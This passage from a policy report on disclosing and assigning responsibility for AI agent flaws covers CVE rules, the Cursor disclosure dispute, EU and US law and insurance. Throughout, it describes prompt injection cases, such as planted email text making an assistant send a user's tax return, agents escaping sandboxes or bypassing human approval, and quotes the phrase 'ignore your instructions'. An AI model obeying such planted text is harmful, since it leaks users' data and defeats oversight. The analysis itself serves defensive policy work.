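| December 2018 | 1 | Tripadvisor excluded its AI product |
| 2021 and 2022 | 3 | Mainly additions to and exclusions from the list of covered products |
| 2023 | 7 | Five began to accept AI reports or widened what they accepted |
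| 2024 | At least 20 | Fifteen first-time inclusions of AI flaws |
| January to August 2025 | More than 15 | Seven vendors addressed AI flaws for the first time |

The table leaves out one entry because its date is probably wrong. Piao and colleagues report that Asana, which makes project management software, invited reports of prompt injection in 2020, but the term only came into use in 2022. They also give two different dates for the change, March and June 2020. Asana may have had the page in 2020 and added the mention of prompt injection later. Without confirmation from Asana's records, the entry is poor evidence of early adoption.

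The other dates show that vendors paid little attention to AI flaws until 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and much more in 2024. It is less clear whether adoption slowed in 2025, because the yearly figures for new adopters must be incomplete. They add up to only about two-thirds of the vendors that mentioned AI. Not every change made a policy more open. Seven vendors refused all reports about AI, although the bank Nubank described its refusal as temporary.

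### An unfixed flaw under the numbering rules

A vendor can accept a report without warning anyone else. Public warnings usually depend on a CVE ID. The CVE Program's new rules for assigning these IDs, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. They distinguish what a CNA must do from what it should do (a recommendation) and what it may do (a free choice).

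Suppose an assistant reads its user's mail and drafts replies. A researcher discovers that a sentence in a stranger's message can make it send that stranger the user's tax return, and the vendor replies that no update can prevent this. The case would go through the rules as follows:

1. *Is it a vulnerability?* The definition includes any behaviour that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Few users would need a written policy to know that strangers shouldn't receive their tax returns.
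2. *Does it matter that the product uses AI?* Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology.
3. *Does it matter that no fix exists?* Under rule 4.2.7, a CNA should assign an ID "whether or not a Fix is available".
4. *Who assigns the ID?* If the vendor is a CNA, it gets the first opportunity.
5. *What if the vendor refuses?* If the flaw is already public, rule 4.2.1.2 sends the case to a Root, which supervises other CNAs. The same happens if the vendor doesn't answer within 72 hours. If the Root finds that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign an ID within a further 72 hours.

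A CNA that still can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign an ID. The rules also recommend publishing a flaw if people other than the vendor need to act on it. This condition fits an unpatchable flaw well, because deployers can limit the damage only if they know about it.

If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that a vulnerability exists, the researcher has to go through a dispute process, for which the rules set no comparable deadline. A researcher who wants a quick decision from someone other than the vendor therefore has a reason to publish first.

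Even the 72-hour procedure may run late. Daniel Larson of CISA told the CVE Program's forum in July 2026 that the CNAs of last resort, which assign numbers to flaws that no other CNA covers, faced growing queues and sometimes had to decide with incomplete technical information.

#### When a CNA can say no

Vendors' best argument for refusing an ID is rule 4.1.6, under which getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detection normally doesn't count as a vulnerability. If a vendor offers a filter for planted instructions and a researcher rewords an attack until it gets through, the researcher has probably only confirmed that the filter is imperfect. The rule makes an exception for methods that are "fundamentally ineffective", which might cover some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

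The rule still lets researchers report harm that results from a failed filter. If the reworded message gets the assistant to send out the tax return, for example, the researcher can report the leak.

Vendors can also point to their documentation. Under rule 4.1.3.4, a CNA may decide that a default setting is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. But the neighbouring rule recommends treating a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation. A warning deep in a manual would therefore be a weak defence for an assistant that leaks mail as soon as someone installs it. The vendor's position is stronger if the user has knowingly turned off a protection.

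The rules allow CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities when attitudes change, and give the example of products that send data unencrypted. People tolerated unencrypted websites for years before Firesheep. They may similarly come to consider an agent vulnerable if it reads mail from strangers and can send files without asking.

#### One protocol or many products

In the dispute over the Model Context Protocol, OX Security blamed the protocol's design, while Anthropic said developers had to check what they fed into it. Their disagreement raises the question of which product should get the vulnerability ID.

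Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's specification. The products share a single ID if there is no secure way to use the specification. If there is one, each product known to use the specification insecurely must get its own ID. A CNA that isn't sure should also assign separate IDs.

OX's description would therefore lead to one ID for the protocol, and Anthropic's would lead to separate IDs for the products that use it. Separate IDs seem to fit better, because several makers fixed their products without any change to the protocol. The flaws get IDs under either description, so Anthropic's argument that developers are responsible doesn't justify leaving the developers' products off the list.

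Anthropic's own software could still qualify for an ID because of an insecure default. Anthropic could reply that it documents the risk, but that would exempt the default only if it were also widely known. OX had to make many separate disclosures, which suggests that many developers didn't know about the default or understand it.

#### What has received an ID so far

CNAs already assign IDs to flaws that involve prompt injection. The general weakness has its own number, CWE-1427, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a February 2025 GitLab flaw under it. Planted text could make GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, reveal the contents of a private problem report. In February 2026, Cursor received an ID for a flaw that let a misled agent escape its sandbox, according to AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-26268 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026). GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*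 records an ID assigned that August to a flaw in an Amazon toolkit for agents, which let a crafted prompt bypass the step where a person approves the agent's code.

All three products had fixes, as did the 41 vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues found in open-source AI software. CNAs may be ignoring the advice to number unfixed flaws, or finders may not be asking for IDs. These records can't show which, because the list doesn't include refused requests.

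If a vendor objects after publication, the CVE list can show both sides. For example, NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* describes a way to run commands through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and marks the record "Disputed". The CVE Program's board discussed such records in October 2025. Some participants wanted a panel to make the final decision, while others preferred to publish both positions and let users decide. If a flaw can't be patched, publishing both positions at least warns people. But a CVE number alone doesn't oblige anyone to act, and CISA adds a flaw to its mandatory patching list only if there is a clear remedy.

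### Guidance still in draft

The CVE Program has tried to write more specific guidance for AI. Its AI Working Group formed in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. The group's early view was that an injection generally shouldn't receive an ID if it only gets past detection, but can if it exposes personal data.

By 1 October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. It covers prompt injection and other problems, and is meant to clarify when a flaw should get an ID. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications built around models, not in the models themselves. Board members asked for a precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

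The programme does not appear to have published it since. Without it, each CNA has to apply general rules to agents, and two CNAs could reasonably treat the same injection differently. The August 2026 rules support the group's early view about detection, but they don't mention prompt injection by name.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

Some AI companies now assign CVE IDs themselves. OpenAI (2025) published a policy on 20 November 2025 as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. The policy covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. A flaw that causes an agent to leak a user's files seems to qualify.

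The policy applies only to flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security work, so OpenAI probably hasn't promised IDs for the injections its automated attacker finds in its Atlas browser. OpenAI can fix many of those on its own servers or with an update, so users may not need to act. They would need a warning if the fix was only partial.

Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). As that title suggests, much of the interest in AI companies as CNAs comes from the flaws their models find in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quotes a speaker who gave that as the reason for considering Anthropic. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 5,087 findings sent to the maintainers of other software,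 who had patched 629 of them.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is also mainly about such discoveries. For an initial six months, it lets leading AI companies assign CVE IDs to flaws they find in others' products. A person must validate each finding. If the product's vendor is a CNA, the AI company must let the vendor assign the ID. Otherwise, the AI company can assign one after 72 hours. Where feasible, it should also propose a fix or another way to reduce the danger. These terms set duties for AI companies that find flaws, but they add little about flaws in the companies' own agents.

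A company that numbers its own flaws can publish warnings faster, but it also gets to decide first whether its agent has a vulnerability. The August rules limit this power by requiring a CNA to offer a way to request an ID without terms that would prevent the ID's assignment or publication. A company that accepts requests only through a bounty programme that forbids publication loses its right to decide first.

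### One report for several companies

Researchers also have to work out where to send a report, because an agent may combine models and tools from several companies, and they may not know which company can stop an attack. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward reports to the model's maker or tell researchers which models their applications use.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, while one from MITRE had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. Many AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know about some of these channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

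The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that finders wanted a short form, but developers needed to know the exact model, its version and how the finder had accessed it. A report about "Claude", for example, could concern a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

FLARE-AI, the team's open-source reporting system, is meant to satisfy both. The finder first states what kind of problem they have seen and then gets only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory. They can download the report or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once. That would help finders like Guan and OX, who had to report similar flaws to one company after another.

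OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE and CERT helped develop the system, so they are more likely to use it. But it only delivers reports. A company that considers prompt injection out of scope can still close a well-written report, and the finder must then decide whether to publish.

### Cursor and the return to full disclosure

The security company Mindgard faced that decision in 2026 after finding an ordinary flaw, unrelated to prompt injection, in the Windows version of Cursor. When a developer opened a project, Cursor searched for Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code, in several places, including the project itself. A stranger could therefore put a harmful program with the right name in a project, and Cursor would run it without asking.

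In *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard says it reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and got no confirmation. Cursor's security chief later explained that an automated process had failed and invited Mindgard into the private bounty programme, which closed the new report as "informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne, the platform that ran the programme, reopened the report and reproduced the flaw. Mindgard says its further messages went unanswered.

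Mindgard published the details on 14 July 2026, believing the flaw was still there. It had waited 211 days, more than twice as long as Project Zero would have, and turned to full disclosure only after coordinated disclosure failed. Mindgard sells security products for AI and benefits from the publicity, but Cursor confirmed the main points and accepted blame for the slow communication in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026).

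Publication of the flaw led the security firm VulnCheck, not Cursor, to reserve a CVE ID the next day. VulnCheck published the ID on 17 July and rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10, according to its record, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026).

The threat of publication may also have sped up the fix. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reported that Cursor had fixed the flaw shortly before Mindgard's post, but nobody outside the company knows when it started work on the fix.

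Customers had trouble confirming that they were safe. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a user of Cursor's forum cited press reports that the company had fixed the flaw on 13 July, but could find no advisory or version number from Cursor. The user pointed out that most corporate security reviews wouldn't accept a news article as proof. Cursor replied that this was fair, and in August it named the version customers should install. An outside researcher and another firm, not Cursor, gave the first public warnings.

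#### Shared responsibility

Cursor defended its original refusal by citing what it calls a shared responsibility model. Customers choose which projects, prompts, outside content and tools to bring into the editor, and the bounty programme generally excludes harm that depends on any of these being malicious. Cursor also offers a setting that opens untrusted projects in a restricted mode.

The argument doesn't fit this flaw well. Customers can choose which projects to open, but only Cursor could change where its editor looked for Git, as it eventually did to fix the flaw.

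Applied literally, the model would exclude nearly every prompt injection, because planted text always arrives in outside content. Cursor has been less strict in practice. For example, it fixed the sandbox flaw in February. But its responses are hard to predict. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reported in August that Cursor had repaired another flaw within three days and then closed the report as "informative". A fast repair protects users who update, but by using this label Cursor told the finder that there was no vulnerability to fix.

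Other coding agents have similar problems. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) described eight flaws across seven agents. Four still had no patch when the details became public.

Simple flaws like the one Mindgard found also make it hard to follow Culp's advice to publish a warning without attack instructions. In that case, a useful warning had to tell administrators which program to block, and an attacker needed to know little more than that.

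### Whether to disclose every successful injection

The vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws suggest an argument against reporting injections one by one. If a vendor trains its model to resist one sentence, an attacker can write another. The original sentence may also fail the next time someone tries it, because the model's output varies. Someone would have to check each report, and a separate CVE entry for every rewording of "ignore your instructions" would not make anyone safer, because it would give deployers nothing to install.

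This is a good argument against collecting the wording of attacks, but not against reporting what an agent can be made to do. If someone reports that planted text in a calendar invitation makes an assistant publish private files, deployers can disconnect the calendar, restrict access to the files or block publication. They can do this without knowing the exact words of the attack, and even if the model never improves.

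Under the current rules, CVE Numbering Authorities should assign separate IDs to flaws that can be fixed independently, and a single ID if they are unsure. A hundred differently worded attacks that exploit the same connection between an assistant's calendar and private files would therefore normally count as one vulnerability. If the assistant could also leak the files through a different tool, and the tool's maker could fix that separately, that flaw would get its own ID.

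Repeated successful attacks can still be useful as statistics. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track trends in safety problems even when they exclude those problems from bounty programmes. For prompt injection, a vendor could publish how often attacks succeeded against each version of its agent and what damage they did. Outsiders could then check whether the agent was becoming safer without reading thousands of nearly identical reports.

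## Which standards, laws and contracts already cover agents

Laws and contracts determine whether anyone has to act on a reported agent flaw. Few rules mention prompt injection, but several are broad enough to cover it. The strictest of these come from the European Union.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires for a known flaw with no fix | Start date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | Makers of connected hardware and software | Report the flaw once attackers use it, and tell affected users | 11 September 2026 | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
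| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main rules | The same makers | Reduce the risk far enough, change the product or keep it off the market | 11 December 2027 | The same fines, and possible withdrawal or recall |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Compensate people whom a defective product harms | 9 December 2026, for new products | Compensation, but no fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Take suitable measures to prevent, detect and control attacks | Originally 2 August 2026, with a proposed delay to December 2027 or later | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
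| California's AB 316 | Anyone sued over harm from AI they built, modified or used | Nothing specific, but they can't defend themselves by saying the AI acted autonomously | 1 January 2026 | None of its own |
| NIST, OWASP and Frontier Model Forum guidance | Nobody directly | Advice on containment | Various | None |

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected hardware and software sold in the EU, and national authorities enforce it. The European Commission first explained the requirements in its *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). In March 2026 it issued a draft of longer guidance, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), and published the final version on 27 July.

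Neither the answers nor the guidance is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission has also not said how the act relates to the AI Act, which it may address in later guidance. For now, agent vendors have to apply general wording to their products.

#### Which agents it covers

The act covers software that users download or install. It usually doesn't cover remote software that users only access online, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the final guidance. But it does cover remote software that an installed program needs for one of its functions, if the program's maker developed that software or had it custom-built.

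The same mail assistant could therefore fall under different rules depending on how the company supplies it:

- *In a browser only.* The assistant is generally outside the act.
- *As an installed program using the maker's own model.* The act covers the program and probably also the model on the maker's servers.
- *As an installed program using another company's model.* The act covers the program, and its maker has to limit the harm the outside model could cause.

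Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should build protection into their own products but don't have to control outside services. In its example, an intruder in a remote system sends harmful commands to a product, and the manufacturer guards against this by making the product check where commands come from. Similarly, the maker of a mail assistant can't retrain a licensed model, but it can stop the assistant from sending files to unknown addresses, whatever text the model produces.

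Many toolkits for building agents are free and open-source. The act's main duties generally don't apply to such software unless its publisher makes money from it, for instance by using it to sell something else. A company that puts a toolkit into a paid product is still responsible for that product's security. If the toolkit's developers won't fix a flaw, the company has to deal with it another way, such as by disabling a function or replacing the toolkit.

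The act requires companies that sell components to ship them with secure default settings, but doesn't hold them responsible for changes their customers make later. That requirement is close to what OX Security wanted from Anthropic in the dispute over the Model Context Protocol. The act would apply there only if Anthropic's free software counts as a commercial product.

#### Reporting attacks

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are using. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines, which start when the manufacturer learns of the attacks:

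1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends general information and a first assessment.
3. Within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, it sends a final report.

The reports go through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA. According to another law firm's analysis, Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), the duty also applies to products that were already on the market.

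A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger this reporting duty. Guan's attacks on three coding agents, for example, would have triggered it only if criminals had used the attacks and the act covered the agents.

Under the act, either a fix or a measure that only mitigates the flaw triggers the deadline for the final report, so a vendor that contains the damage has to send the report even if no fix exists. A vendor that does nothing could avoid the final report, although it would already have sent the first two notices.

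The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. Unlike CISA's patching duty, this duty to warn applies even if the flaw has no CVE ID or patch.

#### Can a company sell an agent that is open to prompt injection?

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not place products on the EU market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to an assessment of the risks. Suppose that a company wants to launch an installed assistant in 2028 that reads mail, opens the user's files and sends replies. Its model sometimes obeys instructions planted in a message. An authority would have to consider four questions:

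1. *Is this a vulnerability?* The act's definition covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that an attacker can exploit. The company would gain little by calling the behaviour a limitation of language models.
2. *Is it exploitable?* An attacker must be able to use it under practical conditions, and not only in a laboratory. Sending someone an email is about as practical as an attack can be.
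3. *Does the company know about it?* Under the draft guidance, a manufacturer may know of a flaw from a public database, a researcher's private report, its own tests or prominent news coverage.
4. *Has the company reduced the risk enough?* The guidance accepts that no manufacturer can remove every risk, but the remaining risk must be low enough to meet the act's requirements.

The company's best defence is on the third question, where it could say that it knows about a general weakness in language models but has fixed every specific attack it has found on this product. The draft guidance partly supports this, because it lets a manufacturer investigate whether a reported flaw affects its own product. The defence is much weaker if the company's own tests keep finding new attacks that work. Anthropic, for instance, has published how often its own attacker succeeded against a browser agent, so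 it could hardly say it didn't know that some attacks would succeed.

The case would then depend on the fourth question. A manufacturer can't set the acceptable level of risk based on its commercial strategy, and high cost alone doesn't justify leaving a risk in place. It also can't transfer responsibility to users. It may give them instructions, but these can't make up for poor design. If no other measure is enough, it may have to change what the product does. Orrick reports that the final guidance kept this last point.

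In effect, the act would allow the sale of such an agent only if its maker limited the damage it could do when misled. The assistant could probably go on sale if ordinary software stopped it from sending anything to an address the user hadn't approved. Planted text could still mislead the model but would do much less damage. An assistant that could send any file to anyone, with only a warning about suspicious mail, would be hard to defend under the act.

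It is harder to predict how authorities would judge an assistant that asks its user to approve every message, because people often approve such requests without reading them. A vendor might also restrict the product to trusted material, as Anthropic did with its code review tool. The draft guidance allows this, but the manufacturer must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and most people's inboxes contain some untrusted mail.

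The software industry had wanted narrower rules. In its position paper *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to require patches only for flaws that affect a product's security in its intended use. The Commission agreed that manufacturers don't have to patch every flaw, but their risk assessments have to cover foreseeable uses as well as intended ones.

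#### After the sale

Manufacturers must deal with flaws throughout a support period, which normally lasts at least five years. The European Commission accepts remedies other than patches, such as instructions for switching off a feature. If a manufacturer can't remedy a very serious flaw, it may have to withdraw or recall the product. The Commission expects this to be rare and mentions hardware in particular.

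Manufacturers must also keep testing their products, and Orrick notes that mechanically repeating the same tests isn't enough. This requirement suits prompt injection well, because attackers adapt to each defence.

Products on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties until their makers substantially modify them. A software update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or significantly changes its security risks. Giving an existing mail assistant the power to spend money would probably qualify. Vendors add features to agents so often that many of these exemptions may not last long.

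The start dates have held so far. Orrick and Freshfields both still gave December 2027 for the main duties in September 2026.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act can lead to fines, but it doesn't compensate victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used online, so it covers browser-based agents that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products.

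Under the old rules, courts judged a product as it was when it went on sale. A manufacturer that can still update its product may now also be liable for later defects, including those caused by its failure to supply a security update, as Freshfields explains. A vendor could reply that no update would have removed prompt injection. The victim could then argue that the product was defective from the start, because people are entitled to expect that a stranger can't take control of their assistant by sending an email.

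Other parts of the directive would help the victim. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms of service, or reduce it because an attacker also contributed to the harm. It can sometimes escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022. A court can presume that a product was defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could make a claim easier to win.

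However, the directive covers only some losses. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they didn't use for work. If planted text makes an assistant delete someone's family photos, the directive may cover the cost of restoring them. It probably doesn't cover savings that the assistant is tricked into sending to a thief, because that loss is purely financial. Businesses can't claim under the directive. Claims for the most obvious harms from a hijacked agent, stolen money and leaked company secrets, therefore depend on contracts and other laws.

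### The AI Act's cybersecurity article

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. The required measures must suit the circumstances, and they include detecting and controlling attacks as well as preventing them. A provider therefore doesn't have to promise that no attack can succeed.

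The article applies only to high-risk systems, a category based mainly on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, so the provider of the recruitment system in David C's example would have to address instructions hidden in a CV. The employer, as deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee the system. A general assistant that reads mail normally isn't high-risk, even though a successful attack on it could do more damage.

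The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into certain regulated products. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate cybersecurity duty since August 2025, but that duty is mainly to protect the model and its infrastructure, for instance from theft.

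### The United States

No general federal law requires vendors to secure their agents or compensate people when the agents fail. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or misleading security practices, as it did with ChoicePoint, but only case by case. The bills in Congress on liability for agents have not become law.

In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to AI, including agents. In early 2026 it asked the public for information about securing AI agents, and Anthropic replied on 9 March. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) cites that reply for the practice of directing users to a list of vetted tools while still letting them add their own. This practice resembles OX Security's proposal that marketplaces check who made each tool. NIST's guidance becomes binding only if a contract, an agency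 or a law adopts it.

State laws cover parts of the problem. Breach notification laws apply whether a thief steals personal data through a weak password or a misled agent. If a company's agent sends customers' social security numbers to a stranger, the company will usually have to notify those customers, even if another company's model made the mistake. California's connected-device law doesn't apply here, because it binds only manufacturers of physical devices.

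Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether it caused the harm or should have foreseen it, and can argue that others were at fault. Both vendor and deployer can therefore be held liable, but the law doesn't divide the loss between them.

No court appears to have decided who must pay when planted text hijacks an agent. The nearest well-known ruling involved no attacker. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The ruling supports holding deployers responsible to their own customers. But Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's statements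 against its own refund policy, while a company whose agent obeys a hidden instruction may have had no comparable way to notice the error.

### Industry standards

#### OWASP's list

In December 2025 OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of the main security risks of agents. The first is the hijacking of an agent's goals, which includes prompt injection. Others include the misuse of tools and the poisoning of an agent's memory. The list describes how developers can reduce each risk, but it doesn't specify which company must do this when several build an agent together.

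OWASP can't penalise anyone who ignores the list, but its earlier work became part of a binding rule. The payment card standard of 2004 required merchants to develop their web applications according to guidelines such as OWASP's, and the card companies enforced it by contract. A large buyer of agents could likewise write the new list into its contracts.

#### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief of 3 June 2026 calls the security of agents a shared responsibility and describes the role of five groups:

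- *Developers* can assess the risks of the uses they expect and work with others on safeguards. They also have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection.
- *Deployers* can isolate agents, limit their access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep records.
- *Tool providers* supply the tools and the software that connects a model to them.
- *Third parties*, such as online shops that agents visit, may be able to detect what an agent has permission to do.
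- *Users* decide what to use an agent for and how much access to give it.

The brief's advice is sensible. It recommends limits that planted text can't override, such as restricting which tools an agent can use, and warns that detecting attacks isn't enough. For higher-risk uses, it discusses preventing an agent from having all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" at once.

The brief is much weaker as a division of responsibility. It mostly describes what each group can do and rarely what it must do, and its entry for tool providers only defines them. It doesn't say who should warn the public about a flaw or pay for the damage. By the tests for a norm, it is closer to a principle than a written rule, because an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken it.

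The brief does offer the start of a better rule by recommending that guidance for each group cover the parts of an agent that the group directly controls. Under that rule, a vendor would be responsible for its default settings and a deployer for the accounts it connects. The brief also acknowledges that asking users to approve actions can create an "illusion of oversight", which makes it harder for vendors to treat every approval as proof that the user was at fault.

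#### Cloud Security Alliance assurance

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, is trying to turn advice into controls that auditors can check. TechInformed reports that an annex on catastrophic risks is being added to its assurance programme, STAR for AI, in four phases from June 2026 to December 2027. Auditors would test, for example, whether someone can bypass the step where a human approves an action. The annex mainly covers events such as large-scale, irreversible damage, but the same test would be useful for an agent that handles invoices.

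The group has also taken over a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they happen. Such software can allow, block, change or postpone an action, or ask for approval, and it keeps a tamper-evident record. That record could help establish whether a user approved a payment or an agent misrepresented it.

These schemes are voluntary, so a company that fails an audit breaks no law, though it might lose customers who insist on certification. Passing an audit may not prevent a breach either, since several companies passed the card industry's audits and still suffered large breaches.

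### Terms of service and insurance

Vendors' contracts usually leave most of the loss with the customer. Under its consumer terms of December 2024, for example, OpenAI supplied its services "as is" and limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Someone who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, even if an agent had lost them thousands. Consumer laws can override parts of such terms, particularly in Europe, and a large business may be able to negotiate better terms.

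Other vendors limit their responsibility by describing how customers should use the product, as Cursor does with its shared responsibility model.

A customer that can't recover a loss from the vendor may turn to its insurer. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusions matter more when an agent controls equipment than when money is stolen. Cyber insurance is a better fit, and some insurers have extended it to AI. In 2024 Coalition added wording to confirm that its cyber policies covered security failures caused by AI.

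Even a policy that covers unauthorised access could lead to a dispute if an agent is hijacked. The insurer might argue that nobody broke in, because the agent used access its owner had given it. British banks once made much the same argument about customers whom criminals had tricked into making transfers. Companies that rely on agents would benefit from explicit policy wording on prompt injection.

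Insurers could also demand better security. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. An insurer that pays for losses has more reason to check whether the audits work than an auditor that collects only a fee. But this pressure affects only companies that choose to buy the insurance.

### Who carries each duty

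| Duty | EU law | US law | Industry guidance and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting reports | Manufacturers, from December 2027 | No general duty for private vendors | Each vendor decides |
| Warning people | Manufacturers, once attackers use a flaw | Businesses whose customers' personal data leaks | Mostly unassigned |
| Repairing or containing | Manufacturers, and providers of high-risk AI | No general duty, though courts and regulators may expect reasonable care | Shared among developers, deployers and users |
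| Bearing the loss | Manufacturers for injury, property and private data, with other losses left to other laws and contracts | Whoever a contract or court holds responsible | Usually customers, unless they have insurance |

EU law places most of the first three duties on the manufacturer, while industry texts spread them across more parties. The biggest gap in both is coverage of financial loss.

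Vendors have a good argument for giving deployers more responsibility. A vendor may sell the same agent to a florist and a hospital, and it can't see which accounts each of them connects. The hospital can decide that the agent doesn't need patients' records and deny it access, so nobody could steal them through the agent however badly the model behaves. If vendors had to pay for every loss, careful customers would subsidise careless ones through higher prices, and vendors might remove useful features for everyone because a few customers used them recklessly.

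Deployers can answer that they didn't create the weakness and can't inspect or retrain the model. A vendor sees attacks on thousands of customers and can change a default setting for all of them, while each deployer may see only one attack, after the damage is done. Small deployers also have little power to negotiate the vendor's terms. If those terms make them bear the loss, the vendor has less reason to spend money preventing it.

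The vendor and the deployer are each right about the parts they control, so it makes little sense to give either all the responsibility. The vendor is better placed to accept reports, warn customers and choose safe defaults. The deployer can better limit access to its own accounts and data, provided the vendor has told it about the danger and given it settings that work.

Control is a less reliable guide to who should bear the loss, because the vendor and the deployer may both have taken reasonable care. Britain's refund rule for bank transfers addresses a similar problem by requiring that most victims be refunded first and that the sending and receiving banks then split the cost. None of the standards, laws and contracts that now cover agents provides for this when money is stolen.

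## How long past norms took, and what made them faster

Britain's refund rule for bank transfers became mandatory eight years after the consumer group Which? complained. That case and nine others give a rough idea of how long such changes take.

### Ten cases, four dates

The last four rows are the unpatchable flaws.

| Case and duty | First demonstration | Written rule | Common practice | Binding duty |
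|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure deadlines: vendors repair a flaw in time or see it published | 1988 | 2014 | 2010–2020 | None yet |
| CVE IDs: security products use shared numbers | 1999 | 2002 | Not measured | June 2004 |
| PCI DSS: processors and merchants protect card data | By 1999 | December 2004 | 2004–2009 | June 2005 |
| Breach notification: businesses warn people whose data leaked | April 2002 | September 2002 | Not measured | July 2003 |
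| Default passwords: makers give each device its own | By December 2004 | September 2018 | Not measured | January 2020 |
| Encrypted web traffic: sites use HTTPS | By 2004 | June 2015 | January 2017 | July 2018 |
| Chip cards (US): shops accept chips or pay for the fraud | By January 2005 | 2011–2012 | 2015–2021 | October 2015 |
| Payment-fraud refunds (UK): banks repay victims | By September 2016 | 2019 | 2019–2022 | October 2024 |
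| Office macros: Office blocks those from the internet | By March 1999 | None | July 2022 | None yet |
| SS7: carriers reject illegitimate messages | December 2008 | Undated | Not yet | Not yet |

"By" means the weakness was public no later than that date, so the true delay may be longer. For example, the card industry's December 2004 rule shows that hackers were already using default passwords, but not when they started. The delay for disclosure deadlines is measured from the Morris worm, which spread partly through flaws that people already knew about.

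The chip card row covers the United States because it is hard to date the first time someone copied a card's magnetic stripe. Britain's liability shift took effect in January 2005, so the period measured for the United States can start no later than that.

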